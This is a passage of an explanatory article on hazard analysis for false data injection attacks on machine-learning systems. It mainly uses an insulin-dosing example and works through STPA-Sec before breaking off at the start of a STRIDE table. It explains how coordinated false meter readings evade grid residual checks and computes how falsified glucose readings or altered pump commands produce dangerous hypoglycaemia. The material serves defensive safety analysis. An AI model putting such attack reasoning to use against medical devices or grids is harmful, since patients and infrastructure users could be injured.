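# Hazard analysis for false data injection attacks on machine-learning systems

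## What false data injection does to a learned system

A false data injection attack inserts or alters data that a system relies on, so that the system acts on false information. The term comes from research on electricity grids, and engineers now also apply it to cars and medical devices. Machine-learning systems are hard to defend because they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Engineers use hazard analysis to work out, preferably before release, how a system could cause harm. For these attacks, they trace which data an attacker could falsify, what the system would then do, and whom that would hurt.

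Much of the specific work concerns medicine. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). About three quarters of them process radiological images. Devices for managing diabetes attract relatively more reports of adverse events, and patients use many of them at home, on their own phones, without a clinician supervising.

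### A sensor, a phone and an insulin dose

Many people with diabetes have to inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can lower it sharply enough to kill. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, put the normal range at 80 to 125 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A person is hypoglycaemic below 70 to 80, and hyperglycaemic above 125 while fasting or above 180 two hours after a meal.

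The running example is a system that helps with that dose. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, typically every five minutes, and transmits the reading to an app on the patient's phone. The app stores and displays the reading and sends it to a machine-learning model on a cloud server. The model returns a recommended dose to the app, which either commands an insulin pump or shows the dose to the patient, who injects it by hand. In the version that Elnawawy and colleagues studied, the model first predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent readings, past insulin doses, meal times and carbohydrate intake, and the recommended dose is based on that prediction.

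This example combines parts that each exist commercially, but in 2025 a fully automatic system with a learned model in the middle was still a projection. Mitra and colleagues noted that year that the fully automated insulin systems then on sale did not use machine learning, although some ran predictive control algorithms to which developers expected to add it. Products that advise on doses, such as d-Nav, did use machine learning.

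The sensor, phone and pump are peripheral devices, which connect to the learned system and often come from other manufacturers. The dosing app Dreamed Advisor Pro, for example, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor. The company that builds the model therefore does not choose the whole system. Patients or clinics put it together after purchase, usually without security training. Elnawawy and colleagues found that an attacker could still cause a wrong dose even if the pump had no known flaws and the cloud server were secure. The attacker could alter glucose readings at the sensor or on the wireless link to the phone, and the secure parts would process the false readings as usual.

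### The consistency check that false data can pass

The problem got its name from Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Grid operators cannot directly observe everything they need to know about a network, so a control centre estimates it from meters, a process called state estimation. In the simplified linear version,

z = Hx + e

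where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, e is measurement error, and H is a matrix, fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the grid, that gives the readings each state should produce. From z the control centre computes a best-fitting estimate, written x̂. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, the software flags bad data. Engineers set that threshold statistically, by assuming normally distributed meter errors and choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms.

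The check works because a broken meter usually disagrees with its neighbours. Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker can get round it. Suppose the attacker adds a vector a to the readings and chooses a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker would like to plant in the estimate. The estimate shifts by exactly c, from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The two added terms cancel, so the false readings pass the check if the original ones did, however large the attacker makes c.

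In a simple example, two meters measure the same quantity with equal precision, so H is a column of two ones and the best estimate is the average of their readings.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0 |
| Add 50 to both | 150, 150 | 150 | 0, 0 |
| Add 50 to one | 150, 100 | 125 | 25, −25 |

The coordinated attack causes twice as much error in the estimate as the clumsy attack in the last row, but only the clumsy attack produces a visible residual. The residual measures only how well the readings agree with each other, and under the coordinated attack they agree perfectly.

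An attacker can do this without controlling every meter in a large network. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually plant a chosen error in one state variable by compromising ten meters. The harder requirement is knowledge of the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which normally only control centres hold. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) pointed this out in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the journal version of the work, and noted that the attacker also needs access to meters in protected places. They added that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model loses accuracy on large grids. The attack does not depend on a linear model, however. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes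 the nonlinear equivalent, in which a function h replaces the matrix and the attack a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) again leaves the residual unchanged.

The insulin system is less able to detect false data than the grid because it has only one sensor for one unknown. There is no second reading to compare with the first, so the residual is zero whatever value the sensor sends. A finger-prick test provides a second reading, but only when the patient takes one.

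Later authors use the term "false data injection attack" more loosely than Liu and colleagues, whose 2009 paper restricts it to attacks where a = Hc. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) covers any attacker who replaces honest observations or adds a disturbance to them, including one who lies dormant first and then degrades the system gradually. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies the term to false values added to normal signals on a car's internal network, whether or not the result looks consistent. The medical literature follows this wider usage, which keeps the original idea that the attacker alters the data but not the machinery that processes it.

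### Inputs, training data and stored parameters

Mitra and colleagues list three targets for false data injection in a learned system: the inputs the model receives at inference time (when the trained model is in use), the data developers train it on, and its parameters, the stored numbers that training produces.

In the insulin example, false glucose readings at inference time affect the patient whose readings are falsified but leave the model intact. Corrupted training data, known as data poisoning, changes what the model learns and therefore affects every patient who later uses it. Changing the model's parameters affects a similarly wide group of patients, but the attacker needs no false patient data, only a way to alter a file.

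Published taxonomies divide these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats control of training data and control of the model as separate attacker capabilities but puts both under poisoning. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), on brain–computer interfaces, also classes direct manipulation of model weights as a training-time attack. For hazard analysis, it helps to treat parameter tampering as a separate category, because someone can replace a stored parameter file long after training, and a careful audit of the training data would not reveal it.

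Most of the medical work concentrates on inputs. Mitra and colleagues call inference-time injection the easiest attack to execute and the hardest to detect. Elnawawy and colleagues provide some support for the claim about ease. They examined 20 FDA-approved devices and found published inference-time attacks for most of the kinds of model involved. They also argue that such attacks need fewer false data points than poisoning does. Their survey is only suggestive, because manufacturers often do not disclose their algorithms and the researchers had to infer some of them from the device's task. They also acknowledge that a published attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

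### How an accurate model gives a harmful dose

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the patient's target is 110 mg/dL. The sensor reports 190 when the true value is 110. The model recommends two units, which is the right dose for 190 but sends this patient's glucose towards 30.

Nothing was wrong with the model. Write d(g) for the correct dose at glucose level g, and f(g) for the dose the model recommends. If the true level is g and the reported level is g′, the total error in the dose splits into two parts:

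f(g′) − d(g) = [f(g′) − d(g′)] + [d(g′) − d(g)]

The first bracket is the model's error on the input it received. Developers measure this when they report accuracy, and in the example it is zero. The second bracket depends only on how far the reading is from the truth. A better model does nothing to shrink it. (The patient is invented and the dosing rule far simpler than a real one, but the split holds for any model.)

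The same split separates false data injection from adversarial examples, which people often confuse with it. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to exploit a weakness in a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs. The classifier misreads a sign that a person still reads correctly, so the error falls in the first bracket. A false glucose reading of 190 exploits no such weakness. Retraining the model to resist adversarial examples would help little, because 190 is an ordinary reading and two units is the correct response to it.

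False data and adversarial examples can overlap. In their experiment, Elnawawy and colleagues used software to search for altered glucose readings that stayed within physiological limits and raised a model's predictions. Those readings were both, and both bracketed terms could contribute to the error.

Sensor faults are harder to tell apart from attacks because both can produce identical readings. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a study of attack detection in connected medical devices, pairs each common fault with a malicious counterpart: a sudden spike with a spoofed reading, a stuck value with replayed old data, slow drift with a ramp attack, and a constant offset with a deliberate bias. Unlike a fault, an attacker can wait for a mealtime and keep the false values plausible to avoid detection. Replacing the sensor fixes a fault, but it does not stop someone from altering readings on the wireless link.

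Faults are good evidence of where learned devices are fragile. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse event reports in which over 80% of events involving machine-learning devices stemmed from problems acquiring data, where the device captured wrong data or none. The reports show that data acquisition, the route an attacker would use, already causes trouble, though they do not show that any attack took place.

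Privacy attacks take information out of a system, whereas injection puts false data in. In model inversion, for example, an attacker uses access to a trained model to reconstruct representative examples of its training data. This may expose patients' information, but it does not change the dose. Stolen information can still help an attacker inject false data. Elnawawy and colleagues describe an attacker who reads meal times and recent insulin doses from a phone and uses them to make false glucose values more believable. Analysts who looked only at the phone would probably rate read-only access as a minor problem.

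A wrong output does not always lead to harm. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models a self-driving car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating and stopped, with an attacker who wants the car to stop. Making the camera system detect a phantom obstacle works if the car responds by slowing down. If its designers tuned it to keep moving, the car drives around the phantom and the attack fails, even though it fooled the vision model. The attacker's best move in one state also depends on how vulnerable the car's sensors for later states are. The model is deliberately simple and the work is at an early stage, but it shows why a list of ways to fool each component falls short of an analysis of the whole system.

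### The vocabulary of safety and security

Engineers use separate terms for the harm, the dangerous condition that precedes it and the weakness that lets an attacker in. The definitions of loss and hazard below follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control.

| Term | Meaning | In the insulin system |
|---|---|---|
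| Loss | An outcome that those responsible for the system will not accept | The patient dies or suffers injury |
| Hazard | A system state that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to a loss | The patient receives more insulin than their true glucose level calls for |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a component that an attacker can exploit | The wireless link accepts altered readings |
| Threat | A potential event, such as an attack, that could cause harm | Someone nearby alters the readings in transit |
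| Risk | How likely the event is, combined with how bad the result would be | The chance of that attack, weighed against a possible death |

Under this definition, a hacked sensor is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones. A hazard also doesn't always lead to a loss. An excessive dose may do little damage if the patient notices early and eats something, but the same dose may be fatal if the patient is asleep and alone. The definition includes the phrase about bad surroundings to cover that second case.

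Risk is the least settled of these terms. Vassilev and colleagues define it by how far a potential event threatens an organisation or system and how severe the outcome would be. Elnawawy and colleagues tie it more narrowly to the probability that someone exploits a vulnerability and the resulting impact. Both definitions need a likelihood, which is hard to estimate for deliberate attacks. Engineers can estimate how often a type of sensor fails by observing thousands of them, but there is no comparable rate for an attacker's choices.

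Traditional safety analysis assumes that accidents begin when components fail, roughly at random, and that analysts can estimate the probability of each failure and combine these estimates. Security analysis instead assumes an opponent who picks the weak point and can make unlikely events happen together. In the two-meter example, independent faults would almost never raise both readings by exactly 50, so an engineer thinking about random failure could reasonably ignore the case. But it is the obvious move for an attacker with access to both meters. The threshold in the grid's consistency check also rested on the assumption that errors are random, so this kind of attack could get past it.

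Leveson and Thomas reject part of the traditional view even where no attacker is involved. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Deploying the landing legs generated false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, even though no component had broken. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues more generally that component failures still cause many losses, but that interactions among parts that all work as designed are a growing cause.

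False data caused the loss of the lander without an attacker, and it could cause an insulin system to harm a patient in the same way. Some safety engineers therefore see little reason to treat safety and security as separate fields. The *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on the approach that Leveson and Thomas teach, defines safety to cover both intentional and inadvertent losses. Under that definition, an insulin overdose is the same hazard whether a drifting sensor or an attacker produced the false reading, and the analysis lists both as possible causes.

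## Tracing false data to patient harm with STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for examining the decisions that control a system to find out how the system could cause harm. STPA-Sec is the version that includes deliberate attacks among the causes. An analyst using it on the insulin system starts with an injured patient and works back to the false glucose reading. A conventional security review would more likely start with who could break into the phone or the wireless link.

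### Accidents as failures of control

STPA rests on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any part breaks. An older model treats an accident as a row of falling dominoes, in which one part's failure causes the next until someone gets hurt. Engineers who use that model make the parts more reliable or put barriers between them. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the need for system-wide limits with airlines that each schedule flights to suit themselves. If they all tried to land at Chicago at five o'clock, there would be chaos, so air traffic control imposes limits that no single airline would.

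Analysts who use STAMP describe a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be software, a person or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a set of rules (the control algorithm) and a stored account of the process's state (the process model). A pilot's process model is what the pilot believes about the aircraft. The insulin software's process model includes the latest glucose reading and the record of past doses. If the process model is wrong, the controller can issue a harmful command even if no component has failed.

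Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had opened as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment. The automatic system's process model was wrong about whether the plane was on the ground, and the crew's was wrong about whether the reversers were open. An attacker who suppressed the wheel signal could have caused the same sequence.

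### Starting from the loss instead of the attacker

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, applied this model to computer security and introduced STPA-Sec. They focused on how a system's structure lets it enter a vulnerable state that a threat can then exploit, whereas security analysts usually treat the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. They wanted security specialists, operators and experts in the system's field to do this analysis together.

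The change reduces what an analyst has to know at the outset. Someone who starts with attackers must guess who they are, what they want and which route they will take, and a defence designed for one attacker may not stop another. The attackers of an insulin system could include a stranger within radio range, a relative with access to the phone, or an employee of a cloud company. All of them can hurt the patient in only two ways, by causing too much insulin or too little. These harms stay the same when a new kind of attacker appears.

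Leveson (2020) later argued that security should cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. A patient who mistypes a glucose value can receive a dose as dangerous as one caused by a hacker.

The analyst returns to attackers at the end, when asking what could cause each harmful command. Critics say that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance at this step, and extensions that follow the flow of data are meant to supply it. Starting from losses narrows the search, but the analyst still has to know what attackers can do.

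### The same tasks under different numbers

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis (which includes listing losses and hazards), models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and identifies the scenarios that could cause them. They consider attackers only in the last step. They call its results "loss scenarios", while much of the medical literature uses "causal scenarios" or "attack paths".

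Hallajiyan and colleagues, in *SAMD*, list five steps for STPA-Sec: losses, hazards, control actions, the circumstances that make those actions unsafe, and constraints. They call the search for causal scenarios the most crucial step of STPA-Sec but do not number it among the five. They consider the first three steps manageable for a manufacturer that knows its device and how clinics use it, and say that the other two need security expertise. *SAM*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, 2024), has four steps, which begin with the control structure and include a check on how the learned model responds to malicious data. "Step three of STPA-Sec" can therefore mean different tasks in different papers, so it is safer to refer to the tasks by name.

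Authors also disagree about how much work the procedure takes. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and more, at a much lower cost. Leveson created the underlying accident model, so these findings are not independent. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call STPA labour-intensive and say that developers of ordinary software often lack the expertise for it. Both could be right, since a method can cost less than the usual analysis of an aircraft and still be too slow for a small company building an app.

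### Losses and hazards

The analyst first decides which outcomes count as losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, ran STPA on an insulin system under development in Canada, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) sets the dose. They listed death or injury, lower quality of life, lost efficiency and lost money. Two of these are enough for the running example:

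- **L-1:** The patient dies or suffers injury.
- **L-2:** The patient loses comfort or independence.

The choice of losses affects the design. An analyst who lists only L-1 could approve a device that sounds an alarm throughout the night at every odd reading. If L-2 is also listed, someone must weigh the drawbacks of that design. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they leave out, so that a reviewer can object.

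Next come the hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses:

- **H-1:** The patient receives more insulin than their true glucose level calls for [L-1, L-2].
- **H-2:** The patient receives less insulin than their true glucose level calls for [L-1, L-2].

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) uses nearly the same pair. The bracketed references trace each hazard to a loss, and analysts maintain such links throughout the analysis.

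In STPA, an analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by stating the opposite condition as a requirement. This step can reveal that a cause has been written as a hazard. H-1 becomes "the patient must not receive more insulin than their true glucose level calls for", which covers every cause. If the analyst had instead written "an attacker compromises the glucose meter", the constraint would be "no attacker may compromise the meter", which leaves out failures elsewhere in the system. Mitra and colleagues report that 126,271 units of the Dario blood glucose system were recalled because some versions of its Android app could log the same reading twice. An analysis restricted to compromised meters would have missed this fault because it was in the app.

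The analyst also decides how finely to divide the hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining them if there are more than about seven to ten. Hong and colleagues deliberately sought a wider range. With help from a language model, they collected 1,159 hazards from 145 losses for an app that recommends hiking trails, then merged them into 50. A long list can reveal unexpected hazards, such as recommendations that send people into ecologically sensitive areas. For the insulin system, a long list would mostly repeat H-1 and H-2 with different causes, which the analyst looks for in a later step.

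### The control structure of the insulin system

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, and with which information. By convention, command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. In *SAM*, Hallajiyan and colleagues derive a template from the descriptions of 20 FDA-cleared devices. The template has six elements: the patient, a sensor, an actuator, a medical practitioner, an interface device such as a phone, and the ML controller, which is the learned model and the software around it. Analysts add or remove elements to suit the device. An electrocardiogram analyser, for example, has no actuator, because a practitioner carries out the treatment.

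In the insulin system the actuator is the pump. The paths are as follows.

| From | To | What it carries | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Sensor | Glucose level | Feedback |
| Sensor | Phone | Glucose reading | Feedback |
| Patient | Phone | Meal times and carbohydrates | Feedback |
| Phone | ML controller | Readings, meals, past doses | Feedback |
| ML controller | Phone | Recommended dose | Control action |
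| Phone | Pump | Dose command | Control action |
| Pump | Patient | Insulin | Control action |
| Practitioner | Patient | Treatment plan | Control action |
| Pump | Phone | Dose actually delivered | Feedback, easily forgotten |

Without the last row, the software has to treat every recommended dose as delivered, even though the pump may have run out or the patient may have ignored the advice. Analysts can find such gaps by checking what feedback, if any, would confirm that each control action worked. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw in control algorithms is to assume, without confirmation, that an earlier command succeeded.

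The ML controller needs more than a labelled box. The analyst should write down what its process model contains, which here means what must be true for the recommended dose to be safe:

- The latest reading is close to the patient's true glucose.
- The reading is recent.
- The dose record is complete.
- The patient will eat what they entered.
- Insulin affects this patient about as much as it did in the data behind the model.

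Programmers of a conventional controller can usually point to the variables that hold such assumptions. In a learned model, these assumptions may be implicit, so the analyst has to infer them from the inputs and training data. Rismani and colleagues found that the developers and users they consulted had limited insight into what their models had learned. If the analyst leaves the box empty, the later search for causes tends to stop at "the model predicts the wrong dose". The obvious remedy is then a more accurate model, which does not help when the reading is false.

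d-Nav, the dosing product made by the company Hygieia, shows how a real device fills in the template. Patients type in glucose values, or a linked meter sends them to its own cloud server, which passes them to d-Nav's learned model. Patients also enter other information, such as meal and sleep times. The model sends a dose to the app, and the patient or a caregiver reads it and sets the pump. In *SAM*, Hallajiyan and colleagues mark six places where false data could enter: the meter, its link to its cloud server, the link from that server to the model, the link between the phone and the model, the app's exchange with a database, and the phone's operating system.

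The original diagram placed the model in the cloud. Mitra and colleagues revised it because whoever sets up d-Nav can run the model either there or on the phone. When the model runs in the cloud, it exchanges data with the phone over the internet. Running it on the phone keeps that traffic inside the device, but readings from the meter's server then have to cross the internet to reach it. The exposed links therefore depend on the configuration, and an analyst who draws only one configuration will miss some of them.

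Leveson and Thomas would leave most of this detail out of the first diagram. They recommend labelling each arrow with the information it carries, such as "glucose reading", and adding the physical medium later. This keeps the first diagram small and lets the analysis begin before engineers have chosen the parts. Security analysts eventually need to know the medium, though, because a Bluetooth link and a typed entry give an attacker different opportunities.

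### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. For each command in the control structure, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The table applies these to a single recommended dose and also to a pump that the app can run continuously, because the fourth possibility applies only to commands that have a duration.

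| Type | Model recommends a single dose | App runs the pump at a set rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | **U-1:** No dose when true glucose is well above target [H-2] | **U-5:** No infusion when the patient has no other insulin acting [H-2] |
| Given | **U-2:** A dose when true glucose is at or below target and no meal is due [H-1]<br>**U-3:** A dose too large or too small for the true glucose level [H-1, H-2] | **U-6:** Infusion starts when true glucose is below 70 mg/dL [H-1] |
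| Wrong time or order | **U-4:** A dose for high glucose arrives after true glucose has returned to target [H-1] | **U-7:** Infusion starts long after true glucose has risen above target [H-2] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable: a single dose has no duration | **U-8:** Infusion continues after true glucose falls below 70 mg/dL [H-1] |

Whether a dose treats or harms the patient depends on the context. A patient with normal glucose may well need insulin before a meal, so U-2 has to specify that no meal is due. Leveson and Thomas also say the context must describe the true state of the system. It would be an error to write "The model recommends a dose when it wrongly registers high glucose", because this builds one cause into the description and leaves out the others.

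By that standard, the d-Nav example in *SAM* is incomplete. *SAM* identifies hypoglycaemia as the hazard and "injecting excess insulin" as the control action that causes it. It does not specify at what glucose level, or how soon after a meal or an earlier dose, the amount would be excessive, so an engineer could not turn the example into a test.

Analysts leave causes and safeguards aside while they fill in the table. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the same four questions to advanced AI systems, does the same. Leveson and Thomas would record U-2 even if the pump already has a dose limit, since the limit might fail or be too high for this patient, and nobody would want the model to recommend such a dose even if the limit worked.

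Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. Hong and colleagues use six, but only because they separate wrong timing from wrong order, and stopping too early from continuing too long. The table can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts, and someone who knows little about diabetes might never consider the hour after a skipped meal.

The 2021 artificial pancreas study makes the contexts precise enough for software to check. One of its rules covers a command to decrease insulin when

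BG > BGT, BG′ > 0, IOB′ < 0 and IOB < β₁

BG is blood glucose and BGT is its target. IOB ("insulin on board") is insulin still acting from earlier doses, β₁ is a threshold, and the prime marks a rate of change. In words, glucose is too high and still rising while the remaining insulin is low and falling. Cutting insulin at that point could lead to H-2, so the monitor should flag it. The same monitor can serve different controllers that share a functional specification. It is vulnerable to false data if it reads BG from the same sensor as the controller, because it will then check its rules against the same false value.

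### From a harmful command to its causes

The analyst now works backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. Leveson and Thomas separate the reasons a controller might issue a harmful command from the reasons a correct command might not take effect. To include attacks, the analyst asks at each point how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn the information. The analyst can therefore list accidental and deliberate causes under the same unsafe action.

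They warn against listing isolated factors such as "sensor failure" or "delayed signal". A causal scenario should connect the steps from cause to hazard, because some harm occurs only when several ordinary things happen together. Three scenarios for the insulin system follow.

In the false feedback scenario, an attacker alters the readings between the meter and the phone. The software stores a high value although the patient's glucose is normal, so the model recommends a dose the patient does not need (U-2). The patient receives too much insulin (H-1).

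The numbers below are an illustration with an invented patient, and a simple rule stands in for the learned model. The true glucose level is 100 mg/dL, the meter's altered reading is 180, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. No meal is due. The rule is

dose = (reported glucose − target) ÷ 50

with no dose if the result is negative. For a reading of 180 it gives (180 − 120) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units. The true level of 100 is already below target, so the correct dose is zero. The 1.2 units lower glucose by 1.2 × 50 = 60, which takes the patient from 100 to about 40, far into hypoglycaemia. The software, meanwhile, expects the patient to settle at 120.

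A little algebra shows how much falsification the patient can tolerate. Write g for true glucose, g′ for the reported value and T for the target. Whenever g′ is above the target,

final glucose = g − (g′ − T) = T − (g′ − g)

The patient's glucose ends up as far below the target as the reading was above the true level. Here the reading was 80 too high, so the patient ends up at 120 − 80 = 40. The sensitivity factor of 50 cancels out, so the result is the same for patients who are more or less sensitive to insulin, provided the rule uses the right sensitivity for them. To keep the patient at 70 or above, the reading must be no more than 50 too high. An attacker who stays within that limit does less damage with one dose but could repeat the attack.

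The display would not help the patient notice the false reading, because it shows 180 too. The patient is also a controller in this system and can refuse the dose or eat something, but gets information from the same phone. Symptoms or a finger-prick test would provide independent evidence.

Mitra and colleagues give a more detailed version of this scenario for d-Nav. The attacker first uses access to the model to infer details about a particular patient, then alters readings as they travel from the meter to its cloud server. The patient, a caregiver or an automatic pump then delivers the wrong dose.

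**A false process model with true readings.** The software's stored account of the patient can be wrong even if every glucose reading is accurate. Suppose the same patient really is at 180 and receives the correct 1.2 units, but an attacker or a lost connection prevents the record of that dose from reaching the software. Half an hour later, the insulin has only begun to act and glucose is 170. The software has no record of the first dose, so its rule recommends another (170 − 120) ÷ 50 = 1.0 unit. The patient has now had 2.2 units, enough to lower glucose by 110, to 70 instead of 120. An analyst who looked only for altered readings would miss this scenario, as would one who forgot the feedback path from the pump.

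**A corrupted command.** In the third scenario, the readings and the dose record are correct, and the model rightly recommends no insulin. An attacker alters the command between the phone and the pump, and the pump delivers 1.2 units. The patient's glucose again falls from 100 to about 40. An investigator who checked the model's inputs and outputs would find them all correct.

This possibility has already led to recalls. Mitra and colleagues found one, in the FDA's most serious class, that affected more than 90,000 users and concerned a potential security flaw in remote controllers used with insulin pumps. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly, change settings and control insulin delivery. They do not report that anyone had carried out such an attack.

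*KnowSafe* (2023), a study of hazard prevention in artificial pancreas systems, similarly separates attacks that change a controller's input values from those that change the amount of insulin delivered. It also includes attacks that stop delivery, which would lead to H-2.

An attacker could also change the control algorithm by corrupting the model's training data or stored parameters. A variant called DeepSTPA extends the method to failures that arise while developers build and train a model.

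### Constraints that a test can fail

Each scenario should end in a requirement that engineers can check. Hong and colleagues give the general example that software with a learned component should not produce faulty information, or should warn the user if it does. That is a reasonable starting point, but a tester could not use it to decide whether the insulin system had passed. The constraints below are more specific, though clinicians would have to supply the values of N and E.

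| Cause | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading altered on the way to the phone | The app must not use a reading that differs from the one the meter sent | Alter a reading in transit; fail if the model receives it |
| Reading already false when it leaves the meter | Without a second measurement, no dose may take the patient below 70 mg/dL if the reading is up to E too high | Supply readings that are E too high; fail if simulated glucose drops below 70 |
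| Dose record missing | The model must not recommend a dose unless it has a confirmed record of insulin delivered in the past N hours | Withhold one confirmation; fail if a new dose appears |
| Dose command altered | The pump must not deliver an amount that differs from the recommendation | Alter the amount in transit; fail if the pump delivers it |

None of these specifies a technology. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution at this stage because it may rule out a better one. "Encrypt the Bluetooth link" would be a premature solution for the first row and would not address the second. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan and colleagues note that electromagnetic interference may affect the meter itself, in which case even a perfectly protected link would deliver a false reading.

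The constraint on false meter readings protects against too much insulin, but it can also cause mild underdosing. Suppose E is 80, the size of the error in the worked example. When the meter reads 180, the true level could be as low as 100, so the dose can lower glucose by at most 30, which limits it to 0.6 units. A patient who really is at 180 needs 1.2 units, and would stay at 150 until a finger-prick test confirmed the reading.

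The other constraints have the same side effect, because most of them work by withholding a dose. An attacker who could not forge a reading might still corrupt every reading, so that the software rejects them all and the patient gets no insulin. The analyst should therefore check the new safeguards against the table of unsafe control actions. U-1, no dose when glucose is well above target, would then lead to a further constraint requiring the software to alert the patient and allow another way to work out a dose if it rejects readings for longer than a set time. STPA is iterative for this reason, and a finished analysis has usually taken more than one pass.

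### When a practitioner stands between output and treatment

ABMD, made by HeartLung.AI, measures bone mineral density from CT scans. In *SAM*, Hallajiyan and colleagues trace the images from the scanner to the hospital's image archive, through a gateway that removes the patient's identity, to the company's cloud server, and then to the learned model. The model's report goes to a medical practitioner through a web portal and to the patient's phone. The researchers count nine places where false data could enter, compared with six for d-Nav.

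The practitioner's treatment decision is the command that reaches the patient, because the system has no pump or other actuator. The unsafe control action is therefore the practitioner's. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe it as a failure to correctly diagnose potential bone cracks. In the form that Leveson and Thomas recommend, it might read, "The practitioner does not prescribe treatment when the patient's true bone density is low enough to need it." The false data would be altered CT images, which lead the model to report healthy bone.

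Unlike an insulin pump, the practitioner has time and knowledge to question a result. They may know of a recent fracture, compare the result with an earlier scan, or order another test. In control terms, the practitioner's process model can draw on feedback that did not pass through the compromised link. But this protection depends on which information the practitioner checks. In the published scenario, the attacker alters the images before they reach the archive, and the practitioner reviews those same images along with the false scores, so checking the report against the images would seem to confirm it.

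The practitioner's independence can also shrink without any change to the software. Rismani and colleagues studied a system being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They drew its control structure twice, first with doctors at the top, free to ignore the alarm and receiving it as feedback, and then with the warning system above them, because the hospital requires them to use the alarm, which makes it a control action. They also listed false and excessive alarms among the warning system's unsafe control actions, since doctors who receive too many may stop responding.

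The same could happen with ABMD. If a clinic expected practitioners to sign off reports in seconds, its control structure would resemble that of the insulin system, with a person in place of the pump. The analyst therefore has to examine how both the clinic and the device work. The analysis should also cover the report on the patient's phone, because it bypasses the practitioner. A patient who reads that their bones are healthy might cancel the follow-up appointment at which someone could have noticed the error.

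## Finding threats part by part with STRIDE, failure modes and attack trees

Most security teams work in the opposite direction from STPA-Sec. They diagram the parts of a system, ask how each could fail or be attacked, and then estimate the consequences. This is the usual form of threat modelling, which means systematically listing who could attack a system, where, how and to what effect.

The methods are easier to compare when applied to the same event from the earlier scenarios. A patient's true glucose level is 100 mg/dL, but someone changes the reading to 180 on the wireless link between the meter and the phone. The model then recommends 1.2 units of insulin, and the patient's glucose falls to about 40.

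### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft. Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have (Beyer, 2026, *TRACE*).

| Threat | Property it violates | On the link from meter to phone |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another device poses as the patient's meter |
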